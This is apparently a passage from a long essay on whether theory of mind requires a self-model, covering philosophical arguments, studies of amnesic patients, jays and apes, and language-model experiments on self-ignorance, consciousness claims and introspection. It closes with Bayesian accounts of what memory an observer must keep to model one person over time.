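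Goldman cites evidence that the same network of brain regions is active when people remember their past, imagine their future, navigate and take another person's perspective. He thinks this is because all four require people to imagine a point of view other than their present one. This overlap doesn't show that taking another person's perspective depends on memory, because two abilities can share brain regions without either depending on the other. Someone who had lost her memory of past events but could still take another person's perspective would show that the two abilities are separable.

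### False beliefs and the narrator

A different argument starts from false-belief tasks, and it does not matter to this argument whether people use a theory or a simulation:

1. To predict what Sally will do, an observer must keep Sally's belief separate from the facts.
2. What the observer takes to be the facts is just what she herself believes.
3. She must therefore keep Sally's belief separate from her own.
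4. To do this, she must represent her own belief as hers.
5. Therefore, understanding false beliefs requires a self-model.

The first three steps establish a self–other distinction, but a thought experiment shows that the next step goes wrong. A narrator telling the story of Sally and Anne knows where the marble is at every moment and what every character believes, but she is not in the story, and no character knows she exists. She can say that the marble is in the box, that Sally thinks it is in the basket, and that Anne expects Sally to look there. To do so, she needs a record of where things are and a record of what each character believes. She does not need a record of her own beliefs, because it would duplicate the record of where things are and would not change any of her predictions.

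In Gordon's account, ordinary people are much like this narrator. He thinks the brain starts by treating facts as available to everyone, without marking who believes them. When a man steps sideways to avoid a puddle, an onlooker explains it by the puddle, not by his belief that the puddle is there. She needs to do more only if this explanation fails. If he is looking at his phone and walks straight into the water, she disconnects the puddle from her explanation of his behaviour, which amounts to treating him as ignorant of it. To treat him as having a false belief, she must also add something untrue, that the path ahead is dry. Likewise, to predict where Sally will look, the onlooker disconnects the fact that Anne moved the marble and adds that it is still in the basket.

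Gordon's main argument for this is that it would save the brain effort, which makes it plausible but does not establish it. He adds that it would explain why young children and some animals can attribute knowledge but not belief, since attributing belief takes extra steps. The reply to the argument from false belief needs only the weaker claim that a system could work this way.

A defender of the argument can object that the narrator is never wrong. Suppose Ann thinks the key is in the bag, but Ben walks confidently to the drawer to get it. To consider that she might be the one who is mistaken, Ann apparently has to think of her own view as one among others, and a bare record of where things are does not let her do that.

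This is a serious objection, but Ann can allow for error without representing herself. She can hold her record as probabilities, with an 80% chance that the key is in the bag and a 20% chance that it is in the drawer. If Ben is three times as likely to go to the drawer when the key is there as when it isn't, seeing him go there raises the probability that the key is in the drawer to 43%. People made a similar inference about the hidden food carts, and the model that matched their answers had no term for the observer.

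Ann would need a self-model to distrust her record because of something about herself, such as her habit of forgetting where she has put things. Knowing about this habit would help her find the key. But she can understand that Ben thinks the key is in the drawer, and predict what he will do, without knowing anything about her own memory.

The narrator can also detect the kind of conflict that Deschrijver and Palmer describe by comparing her record of where things are with her record of what Sally believes. When Ann calls out "You won't need that!", she is responding to a difference between what Ben believes and the actual weather. She does not first have to think of "the sky is clear" as her own opinion. The self–other distinction requires so little of a self because it can be drawn between other people's beliefs and the world.

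The disputed step is therefore from having a belief about where the marble is to representing that belief as one's own. A language model answering a question about Sally is in much the same position as the narrator, because the story does not mention the model either.

### When the other person's plan depends on one's own

The narrator can leave herself out because none of the characters has any beliefs about her. People who deal with each other cannot always do this:

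1. What another person does sometimes depends on what he expects the observer to do.
2. To predict him in these cases, the observer must represent what he expects.
3. His expectation is about the observer, so representing it requires her to represent herself.
4. Therefore, predicting him in these cases requires a self-model.

The argument is sound for the cases it covers, and the mathematics of nested models gives the same result, but it does not cover every use of theory of mind. Sally has no expectations about the child who is watching her, and the student looking for lunch ignored his observers. In Hare's experiments, a subordinate chimpanzee could succeed by tracking what the dominant had seen, without considering what the dominant expected her to do.

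One can also question how much of a self the conclusion requires. To explain why Ben tiptoed past the sofa, Ann could treat herself as one more person he has beliefs about. A defender's best response is that this stops working once she has to act.

Suppose Ann and Ben lose each other in a crowd near two cafés. A friend tells Ann that Ben will follow the woman in the green coat into whichever café she chooses. Ann has forgotten that she is wearing a green coat. She correctly predicts that Ben will go where the woman goes, so she waits to see which café the woman chooses. Ben is waiting for the same thing, so neither of them moves. Mitch made a similar mistake about Charly and Samantha, but Ann has made it about herself. Her beliefs about the woman in the green coat may all be true, but they don't help her find Ben until she connects them to her own choices.

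Raileanu and colleagues' agents have a connection of this kind built in. To model its partner, an agent needs the partner's estimate of the agent's goal, and it uses its actual goal instead. It therefore treats the partner as already knowing that goal, although the partner can only guess. To predict a partner who had guessed wrong, the agent would need two entries for itself, one for its real goal and one for the goal that the partner attributes to it.

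These agents represent their own goals, so they have a self-model in a minimal sense. Someone who thinks a self-model must include the thought "this is me" will say they do not have one, because their designers only fed the same goal into two places. That is the main point still in dispute. Neither side needs to claim that a participant must remember its past, since a list of its earlier choices would be enough.

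### Understanding others by dealing with them

Interactionists reject the starting point shared by simulation theorists and theory-theorists, an observer who has to work out what is going on in someone else's mind. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto, two of the best-known interactionists, hold that people understand others first of all by interacting with them. A baby follows her father's gaze, returns his smile and holds out her arms when he bends down to lift her, long before she can explain why anyone does anything. In Hutto's account, children later learn to explain actions by beliefs and desires through the stories that adults tell and discuss with them.

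A supporter of this view could argue as follows:

1. People ordinarily understand others by interacting with them, without first inferring what they believe or want.
2. The ability to infer beliefs and desires grows out of this interaction and depends on it.
3. Interaction requires a participant, whose actions affect other people and who responds to theirs.
4. Therefore, theory of mind requires a self that takes part.

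Of the four meanings, the self in this conclusion is closest to the self–other distinction, but it concerns actions instead of beliefs. A baby must be able to tell her own movements from her father's to take turns with him. She does not need to remember earlier games or describe herself as a person, and she probably does not need a self-model beyond some sense of what her own movements will do.

Even some of interactionism's rivals support the claim about ordinary understanding. Gordon thinks that people usually explain each other's actions by facts about a shared world, and that knowing someone's social role is often enough. A diner can predict that the waiter will bring the bill without considering what he believes. But if people do not attribute beliefs in these situations, they are not using theory of mind. An interactionist could accept this and conclude that psychologists have overrated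 theory of mind. That would be a claim about how often people use it, which does not settle what it requires.

The argument therefore rests on the claim that inferring beliefs depends on interaction. Children plausibly learn to infer beliefs that way. However, an adult watching a film can follow what each character mistakenly believes, although none of them can respond to her. She may have learned to do this by interacting with people, but she can now do it without interaction, just as most people learn arithmetic from a teacher and can then do it without one.

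ToMnet is a harder case for interactionists, because it learned to predict other agents only by watching them. Interactionists can reply that its predictions fall well short of understanding a person.

Language models handle a much wider range of situations, and they first learned to do so by predicting text. Interactionists can point out that most of that text comes from people who had spent their lives dealing with one another. On Hutto's account, it is not surprising that a system could learn a lot about reasons for action from stories, though he gives an important role to the conversations that go with them. But if the models' abilities come from other people's interactions, a system can acquire them without taking part in those interactions.

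## Experiments that separate modelling oneself from modelling others

If theory of mind requires a particular kind of self, then people, animals and programs without that self should do badly on theory-of-mind tests. A single exception is enough to show that it isn't required, provided that the one that passes lacks that self and the test can't be passed without theory of mind. Most disagreements about the experiments below are over whether they meet these two conditions.

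### Theory of mind without remembered episodes

In *Theory of Mind Is Independent of Episodic Memory*, Rosenbaum, Stuss and colleagues (2007) tested two people who had lost most of their episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through, to head injuries. K.C. had been in a motorcycle accident and M.L. in a cycling accident. Neither could remember episodes from their past or how they had felt at the time (York University, *People with severe memory loss still sensitive to others*, 2007). Endel Tulving, a psychologist who worked on the study, had found years earlier that K.C. could not imagine himself in the future either.

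K.C. and M.L. did as well as a group of 14 healthy people on every measure in a series of tests. One was a false-belief task about the location of an object. In another, they judged whether a character had hurt someone by accident, as Ann would if she complained about the soup without knowing that Ben had made it. Spotting her mistake requires keeping track of what Ann does not know and how Ben will feel. Other tests covered sarcasm, deception and the expressions in photographs of people's eyes. If people make sense of others by drawing on episodes from their own lives, as many researchers had assumed, K.C. and M.L. should have struggled with these tests.

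The photographs are weak evidence, since tests of that kind do badly on both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria. The stories are stronger evidence, since they require a listener to separate what a character knows from the facts. But the comparison could have missed a moderate impairment, because with only 14 people in the healthy group, one person's score would count as low on a standard one-sided test only if it was about 1.8 standard deviations below the group's average.

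Rosenbaum suggests that K.C. and M.L. may have relied on their intact semantic memory, or memory of facts. They could know that people dislike criticism of their cooking without remembering any dinner at which it happened. This would still count as theory of mind, since theory-theorists think everyone understands others by applying general knowledge of this kind. But the study cannot show how healthy people usually understand others, because they might draw on remembered episodes when they have them and on general knowledge otherwise.

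The study also does not show how people acquire theory of mind. K.C. and M.L. had learned to understand others before their accidents, and Tulving said that episodic memory might be necessary for that learning. The study did not test whether theory of mind needs a self-model either, since a person can have a self-model without remembering past episodes. Its tests were also about characters in stories, not people K.C. and M.L. knew. Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that an adult can work out what others think without remembering their own past.

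### Predicting others from one's own experience

Experience can change how an animal treats others even if the animal does not remember the experience as an event. Emery and Clayton (2001), in *Effects of experience and social context on prospective caching strategies by scrub jays*, studied scrub jays, which hide food and steal from each other's stores. A jay hid food either in private or while another jay watched, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had stolen from other birds moved their food to new hiding places, but only if another jay had watched them hide it. Jays that had seen others hide food but had never stolen any did not move theirs.

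No other bird was present when the jays moved their food, so they could not have been reacting to a rival's gaze. They must have remembered that a rival had watched them earlier. Emery and Clayton suggest that the jays related their own experience of stealing to what another bird might do. Simulation theory would predict this, since a bird that has stolen can use its own behaviour as a guide to a rival's.

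But there may be a simpler explanation: stealing taught the jays that birds take food they have seen others hide. The jays that had never stolen had no opportunity to learn this. A jay could perhaps also learn it by watching one bird steal from another, without ever stealing itself. Comparing the two groups doesn't show which explanation is right.

Kano and colleagues' 2019 experiment with great apes controls better for what the animals learned. The apes first became familiar with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some it was opaque, while others found that they could see through it from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a person went behind such a barrier while someone else moved an object. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look towards where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there, but apes that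 had experienced the see-through barrier did not.

Both groups saw the same film, so no cue in the person's posture or position could explain the difference. Povinelli and Vonk had asked for this type of test. The result is therefore better evidence against behaviour rules than Hare's experiments were, although an ape could still pass by tracking registration instead of belief.

It is less clear that the apes needed a self-model. An ape that has looked through the barrier may store the fact that it is see-through, then apply this fact to whoever is behind it. The ape does not have to remember the occasion or think of itself as the one who looked. On Gordon's account, it could treat what it has learned about the barrier as a fact about a shared world. The experiment shows that apes can use their own experience to predict others, but not that they must represent themselves to do so.

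### A game about who knows what

Researchers can test one part of the self-model, the ability to recognise one's own ignorance, more directly in language models. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, devised a text game for two teams of two. The language model plays A, its teammate is B, and C and D are their opponents. Players put objects into containers, move them, and walk in and out of a room. Anyone outside the room knows who enters and leaves but not what happens to the objects.

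Each story ends with an announcement of which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, A can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player what one holds, or pass. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, but passing does not.

Suppose C puts an apple in the box, then A leaves while the others stay in the room. If A must say what is in the box, Ackerman counts asking B as the correct action, because someone may have moved the apple. If A had stayed, A would know the answer and should pass. Now suppose B must answer instead, and A sees someone replace the apple with a ball. A should tell B about the ball if B left before the swap, and pass if B saw it. A player who did the same thing every time would be right half the time.

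Ackerman tested ten people and 28 language models released since May 2024, using 26 types of story. The people did about equally well on all the tasks. When models had to act without a reasoning trace, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. More recent models matched the people at tracking what others knew. None did notably better than chance at recognising that A might be ignorant, and newer or more capable models did no better than others.

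With a reasoning trace, even older models tracked other players well, and several recent ones matched the ten human participants at recognising A's ignorance. The participants came from online groups for AI safety researchers, so they don't represent the general population. Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

#### Why the models failed

Ackerman ran two further experiments without reasoning traces to find out where the models went wrong. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but replaced the choice of action with direct questions, such as whether the player knew for certain what was in the container. The table shows the average scores of some of the more capable models, with seven models in the first two columns and six in the last.

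| What the model must track | Choosing an action from the story | Choosing an action from a list of what players know | Answering a direct question about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A knows | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether B knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (naming B's false belief) |

Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on A's knowledge in the ordinary game, which is what they would get by always passing. When the list said what A had seen before leaving and added that things can happen while a player is out of the room, six of the seven chose the correct action every time. The seventh, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 60% to 43.3%.

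The last row of the table qualifies the claim that recent models match people at tracking others. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% when choosing an action on this task, but the other six models scored 53% to 63%. They often paid to tell B something that B already believed. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about an orange that B had watched go into the bag. Models could almost always name B's false belief when asked, so this is another gap between explicit and applied theory of mind.

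Ackerman's scoring of A's choices also has a problem. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box. If A passes and names the apple, the team can expect to gain p points. If A asks B and B tells the truth, the team gains 1 − 0.5, or 0.5 points. Asking is therefore better only if p is below 0.5. A player who recognised that the apple might have moved, but thought it was probably still there, would do better by passing, which Ackerman would count as an error.

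This objection does not explain all of the models' failures. The direct question was only whether the player knew for certain, so the cost of asking was irrelevant, yet the six models still averaged 61.5%. The costs were also the same when the models worked from a list, and nearly all of them then chose to ask. The cost of asking may have lowered some scores, but the models also seem to have missed that A might be ignorant.

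On the direct question about A's knowledge, seven weaker models averaged 73.8%, compared with 61.5% for the more capable group. The more capable models' scores ranged from 50% to 77.5%, so the difference is not firm evidence that the weaker models are better at modelling themselves. It does suggest that a model can get better at tracking other characters without getting better at this question.

#### Whether "you" in a story is the model

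The stories call A "you", but the language model has not been in a room or left one. It has to take on A's role and work out what A would know. It could do that for any character without representing anything about itself. Ackerman's result might therefore reflect difficulty with A's viewpoint in the story rather than with self-knowledge.

The two tasks also require different inferences. The story describes everything that A has seen. To work out what B knows, the model starts with the story and leaves out whatever happened while B was away, such as someone moving the apple. To work out what A does not know, the model has to consider events that could have happened but that the story does not describe.

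The models may have treated the text as the complete record of an all-knowing narrator, when it was a participant's partial one. Such a narrator would find the first task easy and would never face the second. This would explain why a reminder that things can happen out of sight was so effective.

A researcher could test this explanation by telling the same stories about someone called Alice, stating that the stories include only what she sees, and asking whether she knows what is in the box. If models did as badly with Alice as with "you", they would be struggling with undescribed events, regardless of who missed them. If they did well with Alice but badly with "you", that would be much better evidence of a specific problem with the self.

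The reasoning traces suggest that how a model refers to A may matter. Models that wrote "I" for A were more likely to succeed than those that wrote "you", although in traces with very heavy use of "I", the model tended to keep asserting what it knew. In one successful trace, DeepSeek's R1 wrote in the first person, noticed that its opponent could have moved the stapler, and asked its teammate. In an unsuccessful one, it called A "you", repeated the rule that the game does not describe moves A cannot see, and still concluded that nothing had moved. But in a third trace, it used "I" and made the same mistake. Writing "I" may help a model take A's viewpoint, or models that understand the game may be more likely to write that way.

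Asking a language model to judge what it knows from training is a clearer test of its self-model. To decide whether to answer a question about a country's capital or pass it to someone else, a model has to judge its own chance of being right. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, found that recent leading models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge, but how well they do so depends on the type of knowledge and how the question is asked. A model with this ability could still fail to notice what "you" might have missed in a story.

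Ackerman's findings therefore show that a model can recognise what another character has missed while failing to recognise what its own character might have missed, not that models track others without any self-model. Something similar may be true of children. Ackerman cites research that found children understand this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five, about a year after most pass the Sally and Anne task.

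### Claims about having a mind

Researchers can also change what a language model says about its own mind and test whether its theory of mind changes too. In their March 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues did this with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose safety training discouraged them from claiming to have minds. They altered the models' activations to weaken the effect of this training, then compared the altered models with the originals.

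Both versions rated themselves from 0 to 10 on consciousness and four related traits, and the average rating was about 2.1 points higher in the altered models. Both versions also took three theory-of-mind tests. In MoToMQA, they judged whether statements about characters' thoughts were true, with up to six orders of mental states. HI-ToM tests nested beliefs about where objects are, and SimpleToM uses stories like the one about Ben and the sour milk. The differences between the two versions' scores were not statistically significant on any of the tests.

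A non-significant difference does not prove that two scores are equal. The paper's standard errors give a range of plausible effects for each test.

| Test | Number of questions | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 70 | +2.4 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.2 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 | −2.4 to +3.9 |

If changes of less than 5 points are too small to matter, only the SimpleToM result rules out a meaningful change. The HI-ToM results are compatible with a loss of 9 points, and the MoToMQA results with a gain of nearly 10. But when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the average changes on these two tests reversed direction, to −3.3 points on MoToMQA and +2.0 on HI-ToM. The differences are therefore more likely to be due to chance than to the alteration consistently helping or harming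 the models.

In July 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues extended their earlier work in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They used the same three models and added a second alteration, which pushed the models' activations towards affirming consciousness. The models' average self-rating was 2.17 originally, 4.77 with the effect of safety training weakened, and 7.04 with the second alteration. The paper reports that neither alteration affected theory of mind. With safety training weakened, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MoToMQA and rose by 0.2 on HI-ToM.

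The p-values for these changes imply 95% ranges of roughly −6 to +3 points on MoToMQA and −2 to +2 on HI-ToM. The possible large loss on HI-ToM in the earlier study therefore did not recur, which strengthens the case for separation. Live Science's *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in vampires* noted in September 2026 that the new paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

In the follow-up, Kim and colleagues complicate the result by saying that when they began, all the models they investigated did worse on theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed. This changed as developers released new models, which the researchers describe as an apparent engineering accomplishment. Earlier models may therefore have used overlapping activations for theory of mind and claims of consciousness. That overlap would not show that theory of mind needs such claims, since a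 network can mix two abilities without either depending on the other. Later models keep the two apart, which is evidence that theory of mind does not need claims of consciousness.

The ratings may also have little to do with how a model represents itself. In every condition, the models rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general. The original models rated themselves 2.17 and chatbots 2.41, and after the direct push they rated themselves 7.04 and chatbots 6.95. The alterations could have changed what the models said about chatbots, and each model could then have applied that answer to itself. The alterations also raised the ratings for televisions, cars, oceans and mountains, but had no significant effect on the ratings for people.

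These experiments give fairly good evidence that, at least in three small models, theory of mind does not depend on the model attributing a mind to itself. They cannot show whether it depends on a felt sense of self, because a model's statements about its own mind may not reflect any such feeling.

### What introspection experiments add

A model can answer questions about chatbots in general without examining itself, so researchers have looked for reports that do require self-examination. In this research, introspection means a system's ability to report its own internal states using information about those states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars think human introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others regard it as an illusion. Researchers can test language models for introspection without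 settling this dispute, by altering a model's activations and checking whether its reports change accordingly.

#### Detecting an artificial thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude could notice a change to its own activations. He told Claude that researchers might inject a "thought" by adding activations associated with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right layer and strength. In some cases, Claude reported an injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer.

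Other models may detect more than they usually report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model reported an injection in only 0.3% of the trials with one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by 0.6 percentage points.

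The low rate of false reports in trials with no injection does not rule out a bias caused by the injection itself, which might make a model more likely to say "yes". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that earlier work found this kind of bias, and that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify it.

A model's ability to name the concept is therefore better evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and measured how much the model's answer revealed about which one it was. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts were equally likely, 1.05 bits would narrow the choice to about four. A tendency to say "yes" would not explain this increase, but a model that always named the right concept would provide about 3.2 bits.

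Even correct reports may not show that a model represents its state as its own. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared injections with manipulations of the model's input. Four models often reported an injection in both cases, even when explicitly told to distinguish them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports track the presence of something unusual, not specifically a change to their internal state.

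*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers this objection. Researchers alter one position in a list, or none, without changing the visible text, and the model must say which position was altered, if any. A correct report must therefore depend on the alteration. The paper accepts that noticing an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, but argues from further interventions that its models did not simply convert the alteration into an answer. This makes a case for a limited self-model that covers the location of an artificial disturbance but not the model's beliefs or goals.

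These results bear on Goldman's claim that people must recognise a decision in themselves before they can attribute it to someone else. In Ackerman's experiment, models named a teammate's false belief almost every time. If language models worked as Goldman thinks people do, they should be similarly good at recognising their own states. Yet Claude named the injected concept in only about one trial in five. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different models and an injected concept is an unusual thing to recognise. Ferrara also describes the finding that researchers can train models to detect injected concepts. A better test would check whether this training also improves performance on false-belief tasks. If it did, Goldman's account would be more plausible for language models.

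#### Predicting one's own behaviour

People may learn about themselves partly by observing their own behaviour, as others can. To test whether a language model knows more about itself than an observer could learn this way, researchers compare how well it predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it from the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model should count as introspecting only if its predictions are better than the other model's.

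*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early positive result by Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained another on records of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain. But researchers found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

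A model might also predict itself well because the predictor and its target are alike, as a person might predict an identical twin without access to the twin's mind. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity explained most of models' advantage in judging their own language. Prediction based on similarity would still be a form of simulation, but it would not require introspection.

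Later experiments have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about how each of them behaves. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanations of its own answers helped an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its reasoning trace, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write one.

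*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested self-prediction on a wider range of behaviour. When models had only an abstract description of a test, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Giving them a record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record. Models also learned no more from their own record than from another model's.

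This is close to what we would expect if Carruthers is right that self-knowledge is self-interpretation. The evidence from explanations suggests some access beyond interpretation, so language models may know themselves in both ways. But the outside analyst predicted a model better than the model predicted itself, without sharing its internal states.

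## What must be stored to model one person over time

Language models predicted their own behaviour better when they had a record of what they had done before. Ann also needs some kind of record to predict what Ben will do, rather than what people in general would do. How much she has to store depends on what she assumes about him.

### Eight promises out of ten

Suppose Ben has made Ann ten promises and kept eight. Assume that he has a fixed reliability *r*, the chance that he keeps any given promise, and that one promise has no effect on another. Before he made any, Ann considered every value of *r* from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives

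P(r | history) ∝ r⁸ × (1 − r)²

The probability that he will keep his next promise is the average value of *r* under this posterior, which works out as

(promises kept + 1) / (promises made + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75

An observer who remembers nothing has only the prior, so her answer is 0.5. She would also answer 0.5 for Cara, who has kept two promises out of ten and should get 0.25. If the observer knew that people keep 80% of their promises, she could answer 0.8, which is close to the right figure for Ben, but she would give the same answer for Cara. To treat the two differently, she needs persistent state, meaning information kept from earlier interactions that affects later ones.

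But Ann can forget the dates and details and keep only two counts, the number of promises kept and the number broken. Two broken promises among ten can fall in 45 different orders, and all 45 give the same posterior, because she can multiply the factors in any order.

Ann cannot shrink the record further by keeping only her estimate of 0.75 for Ben. A newcomer who has kept two promises out of two also gets 0.75, since (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) is 3/4. If each then breaks a promise, the newcomer's estimate should fall to 0.60 and Ben's only to 0.69. The estimate alone is enough for a prediction now, but Ann could not update it correctly after another promise.

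The two counts are enough only because Ben's reliability is fixed. If it changes over time, recent promises are better evidence than old ones. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply both counts by 0.8 before adding each new promise. If Ben broke his first two promises and kept the next eight, the estimate is then 0.80. If he kept the first eight and broke the next two, it is 0.57. Plain counts give 0.75 in both cases.

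Ben's reliability may also depend on the situation. Suppose he kept all seven promises he made in quiet weeks, but only one of the three he made when he was busy at work. The estimate for a quiet week is 8/9, or 0.89, and for a busy week it is 2/5, or 0.40. Ann now needs four counts, and she must have separated busy weeks from quiet ones when she recorded the promises. If she recorded only "eight out of ten" and realised a year later that work was the problem, she could not recover the four counts from those two numbers.

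### When a summary can replace the history

Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic if, for a given question and set of assumptions, the rest of the history would add no information. The two counts are a sufficient statistic for predicting whether Ben will keep his next promise if his reliability is fixed, but not if it drifts. *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to an agent's memory, which can discard anything about the past that is uninformative about the present. A memory that can discard nothing more without losing information about the present is a minimal sufficient statistic.

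The general method of replacing a history with a summary comes from control theory. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the framework now called a POMDP, the single-agent model that the interactive POMDP extends. Its summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of an agent in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. It starts in one of the identical squares, tries to go east twice, and never sees the goal.

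| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After trying to go east once | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After trying to go east twice | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent computes each row from the row above it, the action it has just taken and what it has just seen. It can then erase the old row. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that further data about past actions or observations would not improve the agent's estimate of where it is or help it earn more reward.

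The same calculation can apply to Ben. The states are combinations of facts about him, such as how reliable he is at the moment, what he is planning and what he believes, and drift corresponds to movement between squares. Ann's belief state would assign a probability to every combination, and there are far too many to list. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that computing a full belief state is intractable for large problems, though an agent can often maintain a fairly close approximation. A person's mental summary of someone else is therefore an approximation, and it may leave out something that turns out to matter.

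Some summaries, like the bare estimate of 0.75, can't be kept up to date. In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) call a summary "recursive" if it can be updated from its current value and the latest event alone. Suppose Ann tracks only how many of Ben's last two promises he kept. The count is one, and then he breaks a promise. The count stays at one if he had kept the more recent of the two, but drops to zero if he had kept the older one. To update it correctly, Ann has to remember the order as well as the count.

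The order of someone's past actions can also matter for how others should treat them. *Cooperation in Society* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2024) describes a study of repeated interactions in which players cooperated more if their strategies took account of several of a partner's previous moves. The whole pattern of the partner's behaviour was more useful to them than a count of how often the partner had cooperated.

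### Rereading a log instead of carrying a state

Ann could also keep no summary at all. Suppose she writes every promise and its outcome in a notebook and has no other memory of Ben. Whenever she needs an estimate, she starts from the uniform prior, goes through the ten entries, arrives at 0.75, and then forgets everything again. An observer who remembered the two counts and updated them after each promise would get the same answer.

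This equivalence is general. Let *U* be the rule that turns an old state and a new event into a new state. After three events, the observer who carries a state has

state = U(U(U(start, event 1), event 2), event 3)

A system with no internal memory can reach the same result as the other observer by reading the three events from a log and applying the same rule to each in turn. It needs the same starting assumptions, and the log must include every event the other observer used. Modeling Ben over time therefore requires information about him to be stored somewhere, but not necessarily inside the system that models him.

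An observer who carries a state does one update per promise, whereas one who rereads the log before every promise has a little more to process each time. After 1,000 promises, the first has done 1,000 updates and the second about 500,000. But the log preserves information that the state loses. If Ann discovers that Ben's work affects his reliability, she can go back through the notebook and count busy weeks separately, as long as she wrote down the dates.

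No log of a human relationship is complete. Someone who was in the room may have noticed Ben hesitate before he said yes, which nobody writes down. Her advantage comes from what she observed, and a notebook that also recorded hesitations would remove it.

#### Places to keep the record

For an AI system, persistent state can be in at least five places, and each loses something different.

| Place | What it holds | What it loses |
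|---|---|---|
| Weights | The effects of further training on past conversations | Separate events, which blend with everything else the system has learned and are hard to look up, correct or delete |
| Running state | A summary of limited size that the system updates after each event | Whatever the update rule leaves out, and everything if the program stops before anyone saves it |
| Context window | The text of past conversations | Whatever no longer fits, and everything once the conversation ends |
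| External file | Notes, or a complete log | Whatever nobody wrote down, and whatever has changed since the last entry |
| The other person's reminders | What he chooses to say about the past | Whatever he has forgotten or would rather not mention |

Reminders have a weakness that the other four lack, because they come from the person the system is trying to predict. Suppose Ben opens every conversation by saying that he has kept eight of his ten promises. If he would say this whatever he had done, the claim is equally probable under every possible history, and by Bayes' rule the estimate should stay at 0.5. His reminder is useful only to the extent that what he says depends on what he did.

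### When a longer memory brings no advantage

A theorem about repeated games seems to suggest that remembering more about someone is often pointless. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that when the same two players repeat this game indefinitely and one has a short memory, the other can achieve any scores with a short memory that she could achieve with a long one.

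Suppose Ben remembers only the last round, while Ann remembers thousands. After a round in which both cooperated, Ann cooperates again 90% of the time if Ben has treated her well over the past 1,000 rounds, and 50% of the time if he has not. If he has treated her well in 60% of these cases, she cooperates 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, of the time after mutual cooperation.

Ben's next move depends only on the last round, so he is equally likely to cooperate in both kinds of situation. Suppose we replace Ann with a player who remembers one round and cooperates 74% of the time after both players have cooperated. If the new player also matches Ann's average cooperation rate after each of the other three possible outcomes, every combination of moves occurs as often as before, and both players' average scores stay the same. Press and Dyson remark that, to the player with the shorter memory, the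 other's use of older history is just a peculiar random number generator.

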